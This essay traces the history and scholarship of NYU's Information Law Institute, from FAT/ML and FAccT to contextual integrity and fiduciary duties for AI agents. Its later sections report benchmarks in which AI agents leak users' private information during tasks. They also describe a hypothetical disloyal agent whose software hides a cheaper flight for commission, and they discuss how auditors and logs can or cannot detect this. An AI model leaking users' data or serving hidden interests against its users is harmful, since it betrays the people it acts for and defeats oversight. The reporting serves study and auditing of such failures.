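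Hardt's post is the closest thing to a founder's account of the workshop, though he wrote it well before the workshop existed. In it, he complained that computer scientists had done little about the problems Pasquale raised, and urged them to respond to the growing mistrust of algorithms. A workshop at a machine learning conference was a natural next step. It seems likely that the NYU conference helped bring the two founders together around a shared set of questions, and that the mathematics and most of the people who came to discuss it came from elsewhere.

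### From a workshop to FAccT

The Institute held a second conference, Algorithms and Accountability, on 28 February 2015, eleven weeks after the first FAT/ML. Joris van Hoboken, Nissenbaum and Elana Zeide organised it, according to NYU Law's *Algorithms and Accountability Conference*. It was more practical than the Institute's first conference, with panels on media, commerce and education, and speakers including Julie Brill of the Federal Trade Commission and an official from the Department of Education. Barocas, Felten and David Robinson, a policy researcher, had all been at the Montreal workshop. By this time people and ideas were moving in both directions between the Institute and the technical field.

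FAT/ML and several similar workshops led to a full conference, FAT*, which first met at NYU's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. Barocas, by then at Cornell, was general chair. The programme had 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials, and the organisers expected over 450 people, according to ACM FAccT.

The organisers named the law school's Technology Law and Policy Clinic, not the Institute, as their partner, although the location suggests an Institute event. The two local chairs, Amanda Levendowski and Jason Schultz, were also from NYU. The Institute's influence is clearer in the programme committee, which chose the papers. At least four of its 46 members (Barocas, Levy, Selbst and Luke Stark) were former fellows. The committee also included Strandburg, the Institute's director, and Salvatore Ruggieri, one of the Pisa researchers from 2008.

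The next year the conference moved to Atlanta, and danah boyd of Data & Society was one of its two general chairs. ACM FAccT lists Nissenbaum and Strandburg on a programme committee of about 120. Everyone from the 2013 finance panel at NYU (Hardt, Pasquale, Zarsky and the moderator, Strandburg) helped select papers in 2019.

Sebastian Benthall, now the Institute's research director, attended the 2018 meeting and was both impressed and uneasy. He argued in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* that many of the researchers were looking for technical fixes to social and economic problems. He also described the reaction to a study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face recognition worked worst on darker-skinned women. Some of the companies had responded by improving their products. Some in the audience saw this as a victory, while others doubted that more accurate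 surveillance was worth celebrating.

The conference did broaden. It affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, in 2019 and took the name FAccT just after its 2020 meeting in Barcelona. *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (Shin, 2020) describes new sessions at that meeting meant to get people from different disciplines to question the field's assumptions. The conference still holds these sessions. The 2026 conference was in Montreal, where FAT/ML began, and the organisers have published the call for papers for 2027.

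Even so, fairness grew more as a subject than accountability, which the Institute's conferences had emphasised. Laufer and colleagues examined 224 papers from FAccT's first four years and found that 69% dealt with fairness and 26% with accountability. About 10% drew on law. Most of the work on accountability concerned auditing tools or standards that industry could adopt for itself, with little on regulation or how to enforce it. Accountability did become more common each year, and the most-cited paper in the cluster on social science, ethics and accountability was a 2019 paper led by Selbst. But Selbst was at Data & Society by then, so it has a better claim to the paper than the Institute does.

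### AI Now

The White House held a series of public workshops on AI in 2016. Felten, who had spoken at the Institute's conference the year before, was by then a deputy chief technology officer at the White House and wrote the announcement. The Institute co-hosted AI Now, the 7 July workshop in New York, on AI's possible near-term social and economic effects. Kate Crawford, a fellow of the Institute, and Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, chaired it.

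Crawford had been connected with the Institute for several years. NYU Law listed her as "of the ILI" when she replied to Gillespie at Governing Algorithms, and she moderated a panel at the 2015 conference. Her ties may explain why the White House and the Institute worked together, though Felten's may have mattered as much.

The same series had a separate workshop on "safety and control" in Pittsburgh. Researchers concerned with social issues such as discrimination and jobs therefore met separately, in a different city, from those concerned with whether engineers could keep AI systems under control. The Institute was firmly in the first group.

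In November 2017 Crawford and Whittaker launched the AI Now Institute at NYU as a separate organisation. It became independent of the university in mid-2022. The Information Law Institute deserves some credit for helping with the event that gave AI Now its name, but much less for what AI Now did with its own staff and money.

### Who paid

Technology companies supported most of these events. The Intel centre backed the journal issue and the Institute's 2013 and 2015 conferences, and Microsoft cosponsored the 2015 conference. Google, Facebook's research arm and the software company H2O.ai helped fund FAT* in 2018, alongside the MacArthur Foundation and a philanthropic initiative on AI ethics.

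Ochigame calls algorithmic fairness a "corporate-sponsored field" and argues that some of its supporters want to settle what fairness means before regulators do, or instead of them. The conference programmes are mixed evidence for this. Intel supported Governing Algorithms, and the organisers still gave Pasquale a panel on the abuses of finance, but finance was not Intel's business. At FAT* 2018, Benthall noticed that few papers criticised the large technology companies directly and that many examined software used by local governments. He suspected that the companies' power was the reason, though it may also have been easier to get data from a county than from Google.

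When Laufer and colleagues surveyed members of the conference, respondents raised concerns about the extent of its ties to industry, and some asked for more openness about them. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, so the survey can't show how common these concerns were. In the same year, Young, Katell and Krafft published a critique, *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, which compared FAccT with medicine and public health, where conflicts of interest are a familiar problem when companies pay for research on their own products.

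FAccT's sponsors pay into a general fund, cannot earmark their money and have no say in the programme, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency*. These rules should stop a company from buying a session or blocking a paper, but they can't do much about a researcher who avoids a subject because a sponsor might one day be an employer. The AI Now Institute refuses corporate money altogether.

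## Published arguments: from privacy to the governance of AI

### Contextual integrity

Much of the Institute's published work draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, whereas people often think of it as secrecy or as control over facts about themselves. A flow respects privacy when it follows the legitimate norms of its social setting, such as health care, education or family life.

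Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes such norms with five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle" (the condition under which the information passes). The table applies these parameters to three things that might happen to a patient's information.

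| Parameter | Referral | Disclosure to an employer | Sick note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patient | Patient | Patient |
| Sender | Family doctor | Family doctor | Patient |
| Recipient | Specialist | Company considering the patient for a job | Patient's present employer |
| Type of information | Diagnosis | Diagnosis | Dates the patient can't work |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | For a fee, without the patient's knowledge | As a condition of sick pay |

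The referral and the sick note are ordinary, but the disclosure to an employer breaks a norm that doctors have sworn to uphold for centuries. The disclosure contains the same diagnosis as the referral, so a law based only on whether diagnoses are "sensitive" would treat both the same way.

Some new flows of information break a norm but are still improvements. Nissenbaum favours the established norm by default, then compares the old and new flows by their effects on the people involved, on ethical and political values, and on the purposes of the setting. In the employer's case, weighing interests alone could favour either side, since companies gain from hiring healthy people. The purposes of health care make the case against giving employers the records much clearer. Patients who fear that employers will see their records may lie to their doctors or stay away, which puts other people's health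 at risk as well as their own. The same reasoning can justify overriding a patient's wishes, for example when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

Consent is only one possible transmission principle, and Nissenbaum (2025) argues in the lecture *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. One of the lecture's examples is Clearview, which copied over 30 billion photos from social media and other public websites. American law enforcement agencies have used its service more than a million times. The photos were already public, but people who post a picture for their friends do not expect the police to search it.

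One objection is that norms often become established because they suit powerful people. Nissenbaum accepts that this may be true and hopes the second stage of the analysis will expose bad norms.

### Where the theory strains

Inference is harder to deal with. In a well-known case, the retailer Target analysed purchases to work out which of its customers were pregnant. The customers knew that Target recorded what they bought, but not that it could infer a pregnancy from those records. Nissenbaum argues that permission to hold purchase records does not extend to whatever they reveal, though companies tend to assume it does. In her view, information about pregnancy has its own norms, however a company obtains it. The fact that purchases can reveal a pregnancy might even justify tighter limits on the purchase records, much as American officials proposed registering buyers of a fertiliser that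 can be used in bombs.

This reply works only for information that means something to people. A mouse click reaches a computer as an electrical pulse, and people have no norms about electrical pulses. A norm applies once someone interprets the click as a shoe order or a search about syphilis, but by then the data has already moved. Nissenbaum concedes that such "data primitives" escape the theory's norms "entirely". On this account, rival theories do no better, because people can't meaningfully consent to a flow whose significance they don't understand. Nissenbaum was working with Benthall and two others on rules that would depend on where data originated, for cases where the type of information is no longer a reliable guide.

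Machine learning can also sort people by their vulnerabilities without naming the groups. Nissenbaum raised this possibility but left it for others to pursue.

Unequal decisions pose a different difficulty for contextual integrity. Job applicants expect to tell an employer where they live. In the earlier example of a hiring model that favours short commutes, the applicants could all accept every flow of information, and the employer would still hire far fewer people from one group. Contextual integrity provides grounds for objecting to this, since fairness is one of the values in its second stage. But the objection rests on a view about equality, and the five parameters add little to it.

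### What explanations are for

By 2017 several of the Institute's people were writing about decisions themselves and how to justify them. NYU School of Law's announcement of an April conference, *Algorithms and Explanations* (2017), began with the traditional view that making powerful actors explain their decisions reduces error, abuse and arbitrariness. Machine learning can make decisions more accurate while hiding the reasons for them, so the conference was about when decision-makers should have to explain their decisions.

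Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if it is too complicated to follow even when someone can inspect it, and nonintuitive if people can follow it but can't see why it should be right. For example, one company found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. Anyone can understand a rule based on that finding, but it is hard to say whether an employer should use it.

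Selbst and Barocas then consider why anyone would want an explanation. It may simply be a matter of respect. It may also help people get a better result, for instance by telling a rejected borrower the smallest change that would have secured the loan. They think such advice is useful but limited, since it teaches people to follow the rules without asking whether the rules are justified.

An explanation can also let experts check a model against what they know. Researchers found that a model for pneumonia patients had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma went to hospital sooner and received more intensive care, but treating them as low-risk would have been dangerous. Doctors could spot that mistake. If the model had relied on skin cancer instead, they would not have known whether the pattern was an error or a discovery. Intuition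 therefore helps least with new findings, which are a large part of machine learning's value. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under.

Strandburg (2019) argues in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that the people who make decisions in large systems need explanations from one another, whereas most of the debate had been about explanations for the person affected by a decision. Some decision makers set the goals, others turn those goals into criteria, and others apply the criteria to individual cases. Suppose a child protection agency uses a tool to score reports of neglect. A caseworker who doesn't know what the score takes into account can't tell whether to adjust it for an unusual fact about the family.

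Strandburg is fairly optimistic because designers can say a great deal about how they built and tested even an inscrutable tool, and those accounts do much of what we expect an explanation of an ordinary rule to do. It remains difficult to predict how the tool will handle unusual cases, and to get data scientists and subject experts to understand each other.

The 2017 conference contributed to both articles. Strandburg cites one of its panels, on which computer scientists discussed what kinds of explanation are possible. Selbst and Barocas thank participants in the conference and in seven other events for comments on a draft.

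### When secrecy is justified

A common reason for keeping a model secret is the fear that people will game it, as in Hardt's example of the school and the books. Cofone and Strandburg concluded in a 2019 article, "Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy", that this defence is overused. Whether gaming is a real danger depends on how closely a measure tracks what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can change it, and whether their changes lead to wrong decisions. Books in the home are a loose measure of ability and easy to buy, so the school has a case for secrecy. A lender that rewards paying bills on time has a much weaker case, because someone who starts paying promptly to improve a credit score also becomes a better risk.

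The Institute held a conference on trade secrets and algorithmic systems in November 2018, according to NYU Law. Trade secrecy protects a company from its competitors, so it is a poor reason to keep a model from a court or regulator that can hold it in confidence. Contextual integrity is useful here, even though the information is not personal, because it focuses on who receives information and on what terms. Selbst and Barocas distinguish secrecy about how a model works from secrecy about whether it exists. The second is usually harder to defend, because people can't challenge a decision system they have never heard of.

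### Data about other people

Salomé Viljoen, a later fellow, focused even less on the individual. In "A Relational Theory of Data Governance", published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2021, Viljoen argued that data matters socially because it relates people to one another. If a thousand people willingly sell their shopping records to an insurer, and the insurer finds that buyers of a certain food make more claims, it can charge more to everyone who buys that food, including people who never sold it any records. Giving each person ownership of their data, or a stronger right to refuse, would not help those who were never asked. Viljoen therefore wanted democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are legitimate.

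Nissenbaum had also noted that patterns in a dataset can reveal things about people outside it, but contextual integrity is still a test of one information flow at a time. Viljoen instead examines the whole arrangement that makes those flows valuable.

The two of them and Strandburg then wrote "The Great Regulatory Dodge", which appeared in May 2024 according to the Information Law Institute's *Privacy and Data Collection* page. It concerns companies that do the work of a regulated sector without falling under its rules. In the United States, for example, the main health privacy law binds only certain "covered entities", such as hospitals and insurers. A fitness app may collect enough data about someone's weight and habits to infer heart disease, but it need not keep that information as confidential as a doctor would. In her 2025 lecture, Nissenbaum recommended revisiting laws of this kind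 and bringing in experts from each field. The remedy now concerns the regulation of health care, education and finance as much as privacy.

### What a privacy frame misses

María Angel, who spoke at the seminar in April 2026, has criticised this expansion, which Angel calls privacy's "algorithmic turn". If scholars treat every harm from an algorithm as a privacy harm, the word "privacy" loses its specific meaning, and lawmakers may choose remedies that don't fit, such as consent forms to address discrimination. The Information Law Institute's list of privacy research, for example, includes a paper on the trade-offs of making AI fair in criminal justice and several on election security. The list may just be poorly organised, but it is hard to reconcile with the page's statement that privacy is about "the flow of personal information".

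Nissenbaum could reply that privacy has always served other values, so it is not strange for privacy scholars to care about fairness. That is a good defence of their interest in fairness, but a less convincing one of using privacy law, since a law against discrimination may protect fairness better.

In a March 2026 talk on work in progress, Anqi Wang argued that data protection laws promote equality, competition and national security as well as privacy. Scholars tend to assume that all such laws exist to protect privacy. According to the abstract in the Information Law Institute's seminar calendar, treating all these aims as privacy can give governments a respectable pretext for other purposes. If Wang is right, a data protection law can reasonably address discrimination or market power, but lawmakers can't rely on a theory of privacy to decide how.

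Some problems in AI governance lie outside the frame. A company could respect every norm about personal information and still control the models and computing power that everyone else depends on. Nissenbaum came close to this issue when she noted that a company can acquire data through a takeover even when the law would stop the two businesses from sharing it. That was one reason to consider adding a sixth parameter, for how the recipient uses the information. The Institute also held an event on digital market power in May 2023. The usual legal response to concentrated power is antitrust law, and better rules on data flows would not solve most of the problem.

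A model can also cause serious harm without using personal data. If someone uses a model trained on chemistry papers to make a poison, contextual integrity does not apply, because no personal information has been shared inappropriately.

In October 2026 Patrick Lin presented unfinished work on companies that use personal data to charge people different prices for the same product. Shoppers then no longer have a public price to compare with their own, which harms the market as well as them. Lin argued that a law on pricing would fail unless it also dealt with the surveillance that makes such prices possible.

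### Testing AI agents

Computer scientists have taken up contextual integrity. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls it the "de facto standard framework" for reasoning about what people expect of language models. It suits AI agents particularly well because an agent that reads someone's email, calendar and documents and then writes to other people constantly moves information from one setting to another.

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague a list of office supplies. Each scenario included items that the agent had to share and others that it had to leave out, like personal shopping on the same list. On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of cases. Agents that were good at the task were not necessarily discreet. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it should have in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%, while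 Claude Opus 4.7 included everything in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. Simple countermeasures reduced leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points among the runs in which agents attempted the task, and the agents also became more useful.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, gave 12 agents longer tasks, 936 in all, using simulated versions of applications such as Gmail and Slack. In one, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and the agent needlessly sends the hiring manager a background check. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The software around the model also mattered, since Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks in a different framework. Running each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points.

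These percentages come from tests designed to provoke leaks, so they are not estimates for ordinary use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak, and worded the requests to invite mistakes, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing. Goel and Gurevych also searched for scenarios likely to cause leaks, and say their figures are better for ranking agents than for predicting what will happen in practice.

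In AgentCIScope, agents leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time and social security numbers 29.4% of the time, but they leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time and booking details 76.5% of the time. The agents seem to have learned that certain kinds of data are sensitive, the view of privacy that Nissenbaum rejects.

The tests may not be much closer to the theory. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine earlier studies of language models that relied on contextual integrity, and judged that eight of them did not really use its definition of privacy. Some measured leaks of sensitive data, and others checked compliance with the law. The law is a poor substitute for social norms, because photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. Shvartzshnaider has worked with Nissenbaum, so the criticism comes from within the school, which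 has an interest in how others use its ideas.

Much of the criticism also applies to AgentCIScope, which came later. It takes its protected information from a fixed list of 39 types and checks its rules against seven privacy laws. Those rules specify the subject, the type of information and the people who must not receive it, but they do not separately specify a transmission principle. The designers also had a language model judge each case from three attitudes to privacy, and kept only the cases on which all three judgments agreed. This makes the answers more reliable but removes the disputed flows, which most need the theory's second stage.

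Surveys are a better way to find out what the norms are. Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin, a regular collaborator, asked people about information flows while varying the parameters. One question was whether a professor may tell the department chair about a student's poor attendance without the student's consent. Tests for agents could start from answers like these.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) defends the looser approach on practical grounds, arguing that following the theory even partially can make agents more trustworthy. That seems right for obvious mistakes. Sending a background check to someone who didn't need it is wrong on almost any theory of privacy, so developers can fix such behaviour even if philosophers haven't yet accepted the test.

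### Fiduciary duties and AI agents

The Institute's recent work on AI agents draws on the much older law of fiduciary duty. Someone who acts on another's behalf, such as a lawyer or a trustee, often owes that person duties of care and loyalty. The Institute's *AI and Agency Law* page describes research on how AI systems could meet these duties and whether the law should extend them. The research begins from the problem that people can't meaningfully consent to a contract with an AI whose tasks they don't understand. Nissenbaum had made a very similar complaint about privacy policies.

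The page also presents this research as a way to manage AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) and to "forestall catastrophic risks". The Institute was involved in the social side of the 2016 White House workshops, not the safety side, but now claims an interest in both.

More than a decade ago, Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, who was briefly a fellow of the Institute, proposed that digital platforms should owe fiduciary duties to their users as "information fiduciaries." Marks writes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the proposal influenced scholars but never took hold in law. Marks attributes this failure to the nature of platforms rather than to fiduciary thinking, so the idea may suit AI agents better. An agent that books travel or manages money for someone looks more like a traditional fiduciary than a social network does.

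Marks spoke at a workshop on the subject at NYU on 4 and 5 June 2026. The programme, NYU School of Law and GliaNet Alliance's *Fiduciary Duties and AI* (2026), lists the Future of Life Foundation as sponsor. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, spoke about using agency law to evaluate agents, and other speakers came from BlackRock and Docusign. The sessions covered how to assign liability when several companies contribute to one system, which business models could support a loyal agent, and whether fiduciary duties are too weak or too strong for AI. Participants were not allowed to attribute remarks, so the programme mainly records the questions they discussed.

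In October, Benthall, who helped run the workshop, presented work in progress on how to tell whether an agent is loyal. Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest flight and it recommends one at $300. The user can't tell whether it searched properly. An auditor then obtains a log of everything the model read and wrote, which shows that the model was given flights at $300, $320 and $350 and correctly chose the cheapest. But the software around the model had already removed a $240 flight because that airline pays no commission, so the agent was disloyal.

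Even complete logs are therefore not enough. In the abstract on the Information Law Institute's calendar, Benthall warns that the market may fill with bad products unless auditors also know how an agent is built. If customers can't tell a loyal agent from a disloyal one, they won't pay extra for loyalty, and companies have little reason to provide it. Audits, quality labels and lawsuits would all face the same problem, because each requires someone to establish what the agent did and why.

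In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) put more weight on records and want agents to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. They found that checking each action in advance and recording it added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds. They also found 617 security problems in six well-known open-source projects, so many agents are far from having records that an auditor could trust.

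Better records would help in the flight example if they covered the software that removed the cheap fare. But the auditor would first have to know the software existed, and the company that profits from it has little reason to mention it.
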